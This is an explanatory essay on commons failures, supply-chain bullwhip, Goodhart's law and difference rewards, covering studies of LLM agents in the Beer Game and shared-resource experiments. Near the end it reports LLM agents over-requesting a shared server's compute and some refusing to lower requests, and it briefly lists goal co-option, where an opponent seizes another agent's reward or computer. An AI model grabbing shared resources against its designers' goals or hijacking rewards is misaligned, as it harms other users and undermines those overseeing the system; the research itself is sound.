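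All these games have a fixed set of users. Akao and Sorger accept Hardin's story under open access, because users keep entering while there is profit to make. Having many users can be ruinous even without free entry. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) proves that one fishing game has an equilibrium whose total catch goes to zero as the number of players grows. But Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, note that field studies often fail to find the tragedy that standard models of very large groups predict, and they add some cooperation to the models to account for this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that sustain such cooperation by enforcing their own rules.

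Patient households could have sustained the energy reserve even in equilibrium, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute its depletion to impatient behaviour as well as self-interest.

### The same omission in a supply chain

Firms in a supply chain can also ignore costs to one another, which may cause too little activity instead of too much. The economist Joseph Spengler described the problem in 1950. Suppose a factory makes a product for £2 each, and a shop can sell 14 − P units at a price of £P. If one company owned both, it would earn (P − 2)(14 − P). It would earn the most, £36, by charging £8 and selling 6 units.

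Now suppose the factory and the shop are separate, and neither has a competitor. If the factory charges the shop a wholesale price of w, the shop does best by setting its own price halfway between w and 14, so it orders (14 − w)/2 units. The factory can predict this, so it chooses the w that maximises its own profit, (w − 2)(14 − w)/2, which is £8. The shop then charges £11 and sells 3 units. The factory earns £18 and the shop £9, a total of £27. They sell half as many units as the combined company would, and customers pay £3 more per unit.

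Economists call this double marginalisation, because each firm adds its own margin to the price. When the shop raises its price and loses a sale, the factory loses the £6 it would have made on that unit, but the shop's payoff doesn't include that loss. A merger would fix this, as would a contract in which the factory supplies the product at its cost of £2 and charges the shop a fixed fee. The shop would then choose a price of £8 and earn £36 before paying the fee, so any fee between £18 and £27 would leave both firms better off. Customers would also gain, although they would still pay £6 more than the product costs to make.

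More families on the pasture make the loss worse, but more shops would reduce it here because competition would push the retail markup towards zero. With the retail price close to £8, the factory would again sell about 6 units.

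## The case that delays and distorted signals are to blame

According to the third explanation, delays and second-hand signals can make a supply chain swing between glut and shortage even if everyone in it wants the same thing. If the factory and the shop merge, their payoffs no longer conflict, but the factory manager still sees only the shop's orders and has to guess what customers are buying. Whatever he makes today reaches the shop weeks later, when sales may have changed. The merged company can therefore still have a full warehouse one month and empty shelves the next.

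The engineer Jay Forrester made this case in his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) says he used a series of case studies to show that a company's structure and ordinary policies can produce the swings by themselves.

### Beer that is still on its way

Suppose a shop sells 10 cases of beer a week and aims to end each week with 20 in stock. An order takes three weeks to arrive. One week a lorry crashes and destroys a delivery of 10 cases, so the shop ends the week with 10. The manager orders 10 cases to replace the week's sales and another 10 to fill the gap. A week later the gap is still there, because the extra beer hasn't arrived yet. If she forgets that she has already ordered it, she orders 20 cases again, and then a third time the week after.

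| Week | Order if she forgets | Stock | Order if she remembers | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 16 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 20 |

The forgetful manager's stock swings further each time, although her customers buy exactly 10 cases every week. Her supplier sees three large orders, then a month with almost none, then even larger ones, and might well conclude that demand for beer has collapsed and recovered. The manager who remembers places one large order and is back to normal in week 4.

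### The Beer Game

Teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a board game, the Beer Game, that puts people in this position. Sterman (1987) used it in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* to study how players decide.

Each team has four players, who act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player ships what the customer below has ordered, if there is enough beer, and then orders more from the supplier above. The factory brews its own and can make any amount. Beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not shipped costs $1.

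Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see the orders of the player below them, a week late. Nobody may discuss strategy. Each player puts $1 into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total cost takes all of it. The four players on a team therefore share one payoff, so if they do badly, the failure is miscoordination, as Hammond and colleagues define it.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and orders of 4 cases a week all along the chain. In week 5 customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there until the end. Nothing else from outside disturbs the chain.

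Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. Stocks ran out first at the retailer and then further up the chain, and players responded by ordering more. Backlogs peaked at 35 cases on average, usually between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived all at once, and about five weeks later stocks peaked at 40 cases on average. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times the most customers bought in any week, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. This was a case of starvation, because the factory could brew any amount and customers were waiting for beer that the chain could have supplied.

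To find out why, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α(S′ − S − βP)

S is the player's stock minus any backlog, P is the beer ordered but not yet received, and S′ is a target. α is the share of any gap that the player tries to close in one week, and β is the share of P that the player takes into account. The forgetful shop manager has an α of 1 and a β of 0. The rule describes the players well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation in their orders.

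The best value of β was 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the beer on its way. In a team called Grizzly, the factory player ignored the beer on order (β = 0) and tried to close 65% of the gap each week. This player's orders rose to 50 cases a week, and the factory later held 69 cases it could not sell. In a team called Suds, the factory player counted everything on order and closed only 35% of the gap each week. The distributor in that team also ordered as many as 50 cases a week, but the factory player calmed the chain by raising orders less than the distributor did.

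Most players did not realise that they had caused the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, they typically drew it rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then crashing. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, but a player who ignores beer already on order would overorder even with a perfect forecast.

The average team's costs were ten times Sterman's benchmark, but this figure exaggerates how badly the players reasoned. The benchmark was the same rule with the values of α, β and S′ that did best in this game. The rule used no more information than the players had each week, but Sterman chose those values knowing the pattern of demand. With them, the rule never updated its forecast of demand, and a player in week 6 could not have known that this was a good idea.

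Sterman doubted that real managers forget what they have ordered. He suggested that the neglect occurs in whole markets, because each firm knows its own plans but not its rivals'. Developers who see high office rents may each start a new building without knowing how many others have done the same, and together build too much.

### Why sensible retailers amplify orders too

Lee and colleagues objected that orders can swing even when players are rational. They started from an idealised shop that orders each week what it sold the week before, so its orders vary no more than its sales. This is the best policy if past sales do not help predict future ones, the supplier can always deliver within a fixed time, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. By dropping these conditions one at a time, they identified four causes of the bullwhip effect: forecasting, shortages, batching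 and changing prices.

Forecasting matters because current sales usually help predict future sales. Suppose half of any rise above average sales carries over into the next week, and a shop that has been selling the average amount suddenly sells 10 cases more. With immediate delivery, it orders 15 cases more than usual, 10 to replace the extra sales and 5 for the extra sales it expects next week. If delivery takes three weeks, it has to prepare for four weeks of higher sales, so it orders about 19 cases more than usual. In the model that Lee and colleagues used, the variance of orders is then 2.8 times that of sales, compared with 1.75 times for immediate delivery. The shop has made no mistake in either case, but a supplier who mistakes its orders for sales and forecasts from them in the same way will exaggerate the changes further.

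This gave Lee and colleagues another interpretation of the Beer Game. The players did not know how demand behaved, so they had reason to treat a jump in orders as information about future demand. Lee and colleagues still agreed, from their own experience of the game, that players neglect beer they have ordered but not yet received. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the usual operational causes and told every player the distribution of demand. Orders still grew more variable up the chain. Rational forecasting may add to the swings in the original game, but it cannot fully explain them.

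Forecasting can also amplify swings in orders when sales follow no pattern. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi, 2000) considers a shop whose weekly sales are independent of one another, so a good week doesn't make the next one more likely to be good. The manager doesn't know this and forecasts sales by averaging the last p weeks. Delivery takes L weeks, and she keeps enough beer in stock and on order to cover L weeks of forecast sales.

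Each week the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out. The forecast changes by the difference between them divided by p, and the amount she wants to have changes by L times as much. Her order is therefore

newest + (L/p)(newest − oldest), or (1 + L/p) × newest − (L/p) × oldest.

Because sales in the two weeks are independent, their variances add. The variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)², which equals 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p². Chen and colleagues proved that the ratio is at least this large if the manager also adjusts a safety stock to her estimate of the uncertainty.

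With a delivery time of four weeks and a five-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1.6 + 1.28 = 3.88. With a 20-week average, it is 1.48. The longer average is steadier, but it takes 20 weeks to catch up fully with a lasting change such as the one in the Beer Game. Shorter delivery times reduce the ratio without making the average slower to catch up.

Batching also makes orders more uneven than sales. Suppose five shops each sell 10 cases a day and order once every five working days. If all of them order on Monday, the supplier gets orders for 250 cases on Monday and none for the rest of the week. If each orders on a different day, the supplier gets orders for 50 cases a day. Lee and colleagues found that orders often bunch together, and mention manufacturers that receive more than 70% of a month's orders in the last week.

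Price changes have a similar effect. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a retailer raises its stock to 100 units when the manufacturer cuts the price, then orders nothing until its stock drops below 30. The manufacturer sees demand surge and then stop, while consumers keep buying at the usual rate.

### The shortage game

The remaining cause is a shortage, or the fear of one. Suppose two retailers each need 60 units, but the manufacturer has only 100 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both retailers order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets 90/150 of the supply, or 60 units, and the other gets 40. If both order 90, each still gets 50, but the manufacturer sees demand for 180 units when the real need is 120.

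The retailers have no reason to stop at 90. A retailer who expects the other to order 90 must order 135 to get 60 units, and the other would then need to order more than 200. If both know that supply is 100, the orders escalate without limit. In the model that Lee and colleagues analysed, retailers do not know in advance how much the manufacturer will produce. If production is plentiful, a retailer who ordered 135 receives all 135 and is stuck with the surplus. That risk limits the exaggeration, but at equilibrium retailers still order more than they would without the threat of a shortage.

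The retailers in this game distort the signal on purpose, because each gains from a larger order and others bear the cost. The 10 extra units that the first retailer gets come from the second, and if the manufacturer builds a plant for 180 units, it will pay for capacity that nobody needs. These are externalities, like the damage on Hardin's pasture, so the explanation based on delays and signals overlaps here with the one based on omitted costs.

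The remedies therefore change buyers' incentives. Some companies, including General Motors and Hewlett-Packard, have divided scarce products according to past sales, so that buyers gain nothing by exaggerating their orders. A manufacturer can also limit how much buyers may change their orders. In one type of contract that Lee and colleagues describe, a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30% four weeks later, and by up to 15% four weeks after that. The final forecast is binding. Generous rights to cancel orders or return goods encourage exaggeration, because buyers then risk little by ordering too much.

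We can separate the two explanations by asking whether a cause would disappear if everyone in the chain shared a payoff. The shortage game would disappear, because two shops with the same owner gain nothing by outbidding each other. Batching might partly disappear, because shops that counted the supplier's costs would be more willing to spread out their orders. Forecasting from uncertain sales would remain, although a shop that counted those costs would react less sharply. The players in the beer game neglected beer that was on its way even though they already shared a payoff, so their neglect is the best evidence that delays can do damage by themselves.

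### LLM agents in the Beer Game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with LLM agents. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. Most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in May 2026.

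Whether the agents shared a goal is less clear than in Sterman's study. Long and colleagues describe the goal of the game as the lowest total cost for the whole chain. But their sample instructions for the retailer tell the agent to "minimize your total supply chain costs" and then list the retailer's own charges for stock and backlog. An agent could reasonably read this as telling it to minimise only its own costs. Unlike Sterman's players, the agents had no shared kitty to make a common goal clear.

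Over 20 weeks, the student teams' average cost was $3,207. The results for the agents varied enormously with the model.

| | Average cost over 20 weeks | Compared with the students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | 266% higher |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% higher |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% lower |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | 35% lower |
| Qwen | $728 | 77% lower |
| Qwen with current demand and a spending limit | $652 | 80% lower |

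The best model was a small one from Alibaba, named as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text and Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed results. Its costs fell a little further when Long and colleagues told every agent what customers were buying that week and capped each agent's spending. This setup produced the 80% saving that the paper reports.

The saving looks smaller next to a typical team. Long and colleagues compared the agents with the mean of 11 student teams, after leaving out a twelfth whose costs reached $208,920. Four of the 11 had costs between $4,700 and $8,800, which pulled the mean up. The median team spent $1,735. The best configuration was about 62% cheaper than that, but only 6% cheaper than the best team. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick beat the mean comfortably, but seven of the 11 student teams had lower costs than either. Each student team played once, while the agents' figures are averages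 over many runs.

The wording of the objective greatly affected costs. When Long and colleagues told agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In their detailed results, the same change raised costs by 22% for GPT-5 mini and by 70% for Qwen, and lowered them by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, although Long and colleagues describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible.

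An agent's attitude to risk also affects how much it distorts the signal. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, ran a 24-week Beer Game with risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. The risk-averse agents put a secure supply first, as the households in the energy reserve did, and kept extra stock to avoid running out. When the agents could not see one another's stocks, the risk-averse ones amplified orders the most, particularly at the factory, and so sent a more exaggerated signal up the chain. The risk-neutral agents amplified orders the least.

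### Agent bullwhip

Average costs hide how much the agents' results varied between runs. In 25-week games with identical demand and instructions, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged $3,927, with a standard deviation of 45% of that average, and one run cost $8,644. Qwen's costs varied less, with a standard deviation of 26% of its $1,585 average, but its worst run cost $2,847.

Long and colleagues call the pattern behind this "agent bullwhip". It concerns how much a player's order for the same week varies between runs of the game, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a player's orders vary from week to week within one run. In week 15, for example, Qwen's retailer ordered nearly the same amount in every run, while the wholesaler's orders varied noticeably and the distributor's and factory's varied a great deal. The differences between runs also grew over time, because a slightly larger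 order in week 3 changes the stock that the agent sees in week 6.

Changes in demand cannot explain this, since demand was the same in every run. To make sure, Long and colleagues also ran games in which customers bought 4 cases every week. Orders still diverged between runs, and they diverged more further up the chain and later in the game.

Long and colleagues tried to make the orders more consistent by asking the model for each one 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the orders varied between runs about as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a stable policy for managing stock. Voting can remove occasional mistakes, but if a model usually overreacts to a backlog or neglects beer already on its way, the most common answer has the same fault. Voting also does little to reduce the variation when two different orders are about equally likely, since either could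 win.

Even a successful vote would have to remove nearly all of the randomness. Long and colleagues proved this for a simplified chain in which each player smooths its forecasts and may return beer freely. There, random variation in orders grows at each stage, with its variance multiplied by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ),

where θ is the number of weeks of demand that a player tries to cover and λ is the weight that its forecast gives to the latest order. If a player covers four weeks and λ is 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. Over the three steps from the retailer to the factory, the variance grows at least 36-fold. If voting removed 90% of the variance at the retailer, what remained would still reach the factory at 3.6 times the retailer's original level.

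### Spending limits and training

A limit on spending worked much better than voting. In the 20-week games, it cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. In the longer games, where panic ordering has more time to build, it cut Qwen's average costs by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%, and the standard deviation fell from 26% of the average to 12%. The limit stopped the agents from placing the huge orders that had disrupted the agents upstream, but it did not make them better at managing stock.

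Long and colleagues set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which they knew because they had designed the game. A real company, however, would have to estimate demand. If its estimate was too high, the limit would have little effect, and if it was too low, agents could not respond to a real rise in sales.

Long and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on simulated games with randomly varying demand. They ran the games in batches, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. All four agents used the same model during training, so it learned from every position in the chain. After training, each copy again saw only its own stock and orders.

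On the standard 25-week game, training reduced Qwen's average cost from $1,585 to $952. The worst of 30 runs cost $1,353, less than an average run before training, and the standard deviation halved to 13% of the average. Adding a spending limit improved the trained model only slightly. The trained model still chose its orders with some randomness, which suggests that randomness alone does not make language models unreliable in this game.

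Long and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reward based on the whole chain's costs, but the paper's description of the successful training does not fit that explanation. They tried rewards based on the chain's total cost and rewards based on each agent's own cost, and they report their main results for the second kind because it worked best. Their apparently strong evidence that local payoffs were the problem is that separate models, each trained on the costs of one of the four positions, did worse than the untrained model.

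Both the successful and unsuccessful training therefore rewarded agents for their own costs. The clearest remaining difference is that the successful agents shared one model that learned from all four positions, while each of the others learned from one position as its neighbours' behaviour kept changing. Rewarding agents for individual costs may have worked best partly because those costs show more clearly which decision was at fault. Even so, agents trained on their own costs ran the chain cheaply and steadily once they had learned to cope with its delays, as Forrester and Sterman would have expected.

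## The case that the payoff is a badly chosen measure

In the Beer Game, agents that learned from their own costs ended up running the whole chain at low cost, so each agent's cost was a good enough measure of what the chain's designer wanted. The fourth explanation is that in other systems the designer chose a worse measure. The agents do what the payoff rewards, but once they pursue it hard enough, a higher payoff no longer means a better outcome for the system, and the system suffers.

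Manheim extends Goodhart's law to several optimisers. He defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could have done well hurts its own outcome because of what other agents do. Nobody has to intend harm, and the system as a whole does not have to fail. If two shops' pricing programs undercut each other until both sell at a loss, both shops have failed in this sense, although the market still works and customers benefit from the low prices. Sellers who jointly keep prices high have not failed in this sense, because they all get what they want.

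Manheim separates an agent's goal from its metric, or proxy, and lists five kinds of failure. Two of them, accidental steering and coordination failure, can happen among agents that mean one another no harm. The other three involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model of the system; in input spoofing and filtering, it feeds the victim false or selected evidence; and in goal co-option, it takes control of the victim's reward or the computer the victim runs on. Manheim was unsure that the list was complete when he first sketched it in a blog post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*. In the later paper he calls it conceptually complete, but warns that larger groups may fail in further ways.

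### Accidental steering

In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, and where that agent's metric is misleading. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent's metric is its own activity, x_i. The agents share one goal, which equals a + X when their total activity X is at or below a threshold T, and a − X when it is above. Suppose there are four agents, T is 10 and a is 20. Each agent starts with an activity of 2 and considers raising it to 3.

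| Agents that have gone up to 3 | Total | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 28 |
| One | 9 | 29 |
| Two | 10 | 30 |
| Three | 11 | 9 |
| Four | 12 | 8 |

An agent that tries the change alone sees both its metric and the goal improve. Once all four have made it, every metric is 50% higher, but the goal has dropped from 28 to 8. The agents want the same thing, but none can see what the others are doing. Manheim compares this to fishing in several regions, where each group sees only its local fish and the whole population collapses when the combined catch gets too large.

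He also expects that uncoordinated agents will tend to change many parts of a system at once, because a factor that nobody else is manipulating usually offers easier gains. He cites work by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath on academic research, where scientists find new ways to weaken their statistical methods and so damage the science they all depend on.

Even two simple agents can get out of control. The biologist Michael Eisen described a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program always sets its price 1% below its rival's, and the other always sets its price 25% above. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $10 million after 58 rounds. Either formula would be harmless if the rival's price were fixed.

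### Bidding for a fixed resource

Manheim uses the term *coordination failure* only for agents that clash even though their goals are compatible. In his model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend their remaining money exploiting it. Bidding only changes how the resource is divided.

One of his examples is research funding. Suppose two laboratories have 100 working days each, and a funder divides a grant between them in proportion to the days they spend on their applications. A laboratory's research output is its share of the grant multiplied by the days it has left. If both spend one day applying, each gets half the grant and produces 49.5, for a total of 99. But a laboratory that spends ten days while its rival spends one gets ten-elevenths of the grant and produces about 82. At equilibrium, both spend 33⅓ days applying. Each still gets half the grant, but their total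 output falls to 67. With ten laboratories, each spends 47 days and the total falls to 53.

If both laboratories care about the progress of science, each has chosen a poor measure by maximising its own output. A laboratory that maximised their combined output would have no reason to write a longer application. Manheim adds that a less capable agent may set back its own goal by winning resources that it uses badly.

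### Is this just another name for externalities?

An economist could object that many supposed cases of Goodhart's law are just externalities because, as with Hardin's herdsmen, nobody chose the payoff to represent everyone's welfare. Manheim partly concedes this. He excludes systems that never try to serve social preferences such as fairness, and considers them more basic failures of design. He also notes that fishing groups are usually selfish, unlike the collaborating agents in his model.

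One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the agents would do if they knew the facts. In the threshold model, an agent that learned the total was 12 would cut its activity from 3 to 1, because that would raise the value of its goal from 8 to 30. On the pasture, five families that learned they were keeping 10 units instead of the best total of 6 would change nothing, because each already earns as much as it can given what the others do. Goodhart's law explains the agents' mistake in the threshold model but adds little to Hardin's account of the families.

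The reply to the economist is that people deliberately set more payoffs than it seems. Owners set the profit target that decides a manager's bonus, regulators write market rules, and programmers write an AI agent's prompt. In Manheim's example, a program sets an electricity market's prices and each producer's output by known criteria, so an owner can raise prices by strategically timing the maintenance of power plants or lines. He says Enron did this legally. Enron wanted the profit itself, so for Enron the higher bills were an externality. But the market's designers had presumably meant their criteria to deliver cheap power, so for them a proxy had failed. Treating the problem as an externality suggests charging Enron for the harm, while treating it as a failed proxy suggests rewriting the criteria.

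The reply is strongest for AI agents, because somebody wrote or trained every aim they have. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three LLM agents a three-step project that could succeed only if the agents claimed every step. The prompts described the agents as reward-seeking, and some steps offered more reward for the time they took than others. In nine of 18 runs, at least one step was still unclaimed after five rounds. The reward was a badly chosen measure because the designer wanted a finished project but rewarded individual steps.

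Even so, the theory of externalities is useful for repairing a bad measure, because it identifies what the measure leaves out. Suppose a manager running the pasture for all five families told each to maximise its own earnings. That measure would fail at a total of 6 units, where one more unit still adds 4.8 to its owner's earnings but nothing to the families' combined earnings.

### When more pressure on a measure is harmless

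*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially how often that gap is extreme. The gap is heavy-tailed if huge values are rare but do occur, as with earthquake losses, and light-tailed if they practically never occur, as with the errors of a good kitchen scale.

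Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat optimisation as selection. They keep only the cases that score above some level m on the measure, then raise m and see what happens to the goal. They add a benign form of the law, in which the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the measure vanishes. This happens if the goal and the gap between measure and goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. For example, if the goal and the gap are independent and the goal has four times the variance, the average goal among the selected cases eventually rises by about 0.8 for every point added to m. The correlation vanishes because the remaining cases all have nearly the same score.

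In their example of the strong form, the goal is light-tailed, the gap is heavy-tailed, and the largest gaps tend to occur where the goal is low. Selection then yields cases with an enormous gap and almost none of the goal. For one distribution of the gap, the average goal eventually falls in proportion to 1/m², so doubling m cuts it to a quarter.

These models have one optimiser and no opponents, but they are relevant to groups of agents when someone selects the best scorers. A buyer who takes the best-scoring of 10,000 suppliers applies much stronger selection than one who chooses among ten. If the gap between metric and goal is light-tailed, the wider choice should still lead to a better supplier, but if the gap is heavy-tailed, it can lead to a worse one. The results do not carry over to accidental steering, where the gap depends on what the other agents do. In the threshold model, for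 example, an agent with a metric of 3 may have a goal of 29 or 8, depending on the others' actions.

### Designing a payoff that stays aligned

If badly chosen payoffs cause these failures, better ones should prevent them. From the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to design local payoffs for large groups of learning programs, under the name *collective intelligence*.

They wanted payoffs to be *factored*, their term for aligned with the system outcome. A payoff is factored if, whenever an agent changes only its own action, its payoff rises exactly when the system outcome rises. The best outcome for the system is then also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent could gain by changing its own action only if the change also improved the system outcome, which is already the best possible.

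Giving every agent the system total as its payoff meets this condition, but the signal is noisy. As *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains, an agent in a large system has trouble telling how its own action affects a total that depends on everyone. Suppose the total is the sum of the agents' contributions, and 100 other agents are experimenting, each with a contribution that varies with a standard deviation of 1. Together they make the total vary with a standard deviation of 10. If an agent has a new option that would add 1 to the total, it would have to try the old and new options about 800 times each to be reasonably sure which was better. With 10,000 other agents, it would need about 80,000 trials of each.

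Wolpert and Tumer's solution, now usually called the *difference reward*, gives an agent the system outcome with its action minus the outcome without it, holding everyone else's actions fixed. They named it the Wonderful Life utility, after the 1946 film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. The reward is aligned because the agent cannot affect the subtracted term, so any change in its action alters its reward and the system outcome by the same amount. It is less noisy because most of the other agents' effects appear in both terms and cancel. In the example with 100 other agents, all of their effects cancel, so one trial of each option is enough.

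*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* tests this on agents that each choose one night of the week to go to a bar, which is worth visiting only if attendance is about right. Agents with the difference reward converged on the best pattern of attendance. A reward that split each night's value equally among those who came worked badly however many agents there were. An equal split gives each newcomer the average payoff, as Gordon's fishery does. The agents used a deliberately primitive learning method, so the experiment illustrates the principle more than it predicts how modern systems would behave.

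On the pasture, the system outcome is X(12 − X). If the other families keep Y units, family i's difference reward is

X(12 − X) − Y(12 − Y), which equals x_i(12 − X) − x_iY.

The first term on the right is the family's own earnings, and the second is the loss it causes the others. With Y fixed, the reward is highest when 12 − 2x_i − 2Y = 0, or x_i + Y = 6. Every family faces the same condition, so the equilibrium total is 6 for any number of families, and the total payoff is 36. If there are five families and each keeps 1.2 units, each family's reward is 1.44, the same amount it would have left after paying the corrective charge of 4.8 per unit.

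But the difference reward does not determine who keeps the 6 units. Suppose the five families have 2 units each, for a total payoff of 20. Without the first family the total payoff would be 32, so its reward is −12 and it does best to give up its livestock. If the families adjust in turn, the second gives up its livestock too, and the other three stay at 2 units. The total is now the ideal 6 units, but two families have nothing. If all five adjust at once, they all give up their livestock, and at the next step each sees an empty pasture and puts 6 units on it. They would avoid this swing by adjusting more slowly, but the reward alone does not guarantee that they will.

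Computing the reward requires a formula for the system outcome, the total number of units, and the number that each family keeps. The designer does not have to work out the best total, unlike the regulator who sets a charge in advance. But nobody can observe the pasture without a given family, so the designer has to model that case, and errors in the model become errors in the reward. In the bar game, an agent needs only the total attendance on the night it went. The energy reserve is harder because a kilowatt-hour drawn tonight affects every later refill, and the calculation would have to remove all those effects.

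Other versions subtract a different quantity, such as the outcome averaged over all the actions the agent could have taken. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, any reward of this general form is aligned, but a group cannot in general have payoffs that are both fully aligned and entirely free of noise from other agents. All of these rewards also inherit any faults in how the system outcome is measured. If the pasture's formula omits the river that the animals pollute, the families will still pollute it, however well their payoffs align with the formula.

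### Rewriting the prompt

Designers of LLM agents usually state the payoff in words, so the obvious way to improve the measure is to reword it. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues tested this on five agents that shared a server and produced images, text, video, code and speech. Each agent did better work with more computing power. The server had 20 teraflops to give out each round (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second), and each agent could ask for between 2 and 8. If the requests came to 20 or less, every agent got what it asked for. Otherwise the server multiplied each request by (20/total)², which left some capacity unused.

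| Each agent asks for | Total requested | Each agent gets | Server delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 6 | 30 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| 8 | 40 | 2 | 10 |

An agent that cares only about its own work should always ask for 8. If the others ask for 4 each, it gets 5.6 and they get 2.8. If the others ask for 8, it gets 2 by also asking for 8 and only 1.2 by asking for 4. When all five reason this way, each gets 2, the same as if they had all asked for the minimum.

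Huang and colleagues compared three prompts that gave the agents the same two goals. The self-first prompt put the quality of the agent's own work first and avoiding the server's cuts second. The system-first prompt reversed the order, and the third prompt didn't rank the goals. They ran each prompt three times, with five rounds per run, and the agents received a report on the allocations and cuts after each round.

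The server lost less capacity with the system-first and unranked prompts than with the self-first prompt, but no prompt stopped the overload. Some agents consistently refused to lower their requests, and Huang and colleagues interpret this as relying on the others to lower theirs. The experiment had so few runs that it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Rewording the prompts could have only a limited effect, because the server still gave more to agents that asked for more, and every prompt still included an instruction to do high-quality work. An instruction to keep the total within 20 also does not specify each agent's share. Suppose all five agents want to avoid the cuts, and each requests 4.5 because it guesses that the others will leave it that much. The total is then 22.5, so the server cuts every request and each agent gets 3.6. Here the failure comes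 from miscoordination rather than conflict, so better motives will not fix it.

A difference reward would remove the gain from asking for too much. Suppose an agent's work improves in direct proportion to the computing power it gets. If everyone asks for 4, each agent's difference reward is 4, because the server delivers 20 with the agent and 16 without it. If one agent asks for 8 instead, the server delivers 16.7, and that agent's reward drops to 0.7. The agents would still have to work out how to divide the 20, and Huang and colleagues did not test such a reward. They conclude that systems like this may need firmer coordination mechanisms or hard limits. A cap of 4 per agent would prevent every overload regardless of the prompts, but it would leave capacity idle whenever one agent needed less than 4 and another could have used more.

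## The case that rules among users prevent collapse

A cap on requests would have stopped the shared server from overloading, but someone has to choose the cap and enforce it. The fifth explanation is that users can often do this themselves, and that whether a shared resource collapses depends mostly on the rules they make and how well they keep them.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom argued that Hardin's herdsmen are trapped only because his story gives them no way to change the rules. People who share a real pasture can meet, argue and agree on limits. She gathered studies of pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals that their users had managed for generations without dividing them into private property or handing control to the state.

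### Törbel and Alanya

The villagers of Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, owned their summer pasture in common. In 1483 they signed articles setting up an association to regulate it. Under a rule dating from 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter feed came from each family's own hay meadows, so a family could not add cows just because the summer grass was free. Cheating was hard because the villagers counted the cows each summer to work out everyone's share of the cheese. The official who fined people for breaking the limit kept half of each fine. Outsiders who bought land in the village got no grazing rights with it.

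In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Over the next decade, members of the local cooperative worked out a system of turns. Each September the fishers drew lots for named sites, spaced so that one net did not block the next. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January and one site west every day from January to May, which gave everyone a similar chance at the migrating fish. A fisher who found someone else at his site on a good day had good reason to object, so the group did not need to pay an inspector.

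Alanya's rules allocated fishing spots but did not limit the total catch, so they are better evidence that users can end a wasteful conflict than that they can preserve a fish stock. Ostrom rated Alanya's arrangement as fragile, unlike Törbel's.

She found eight *design principles* that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
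- The rules suit local conditions, and users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
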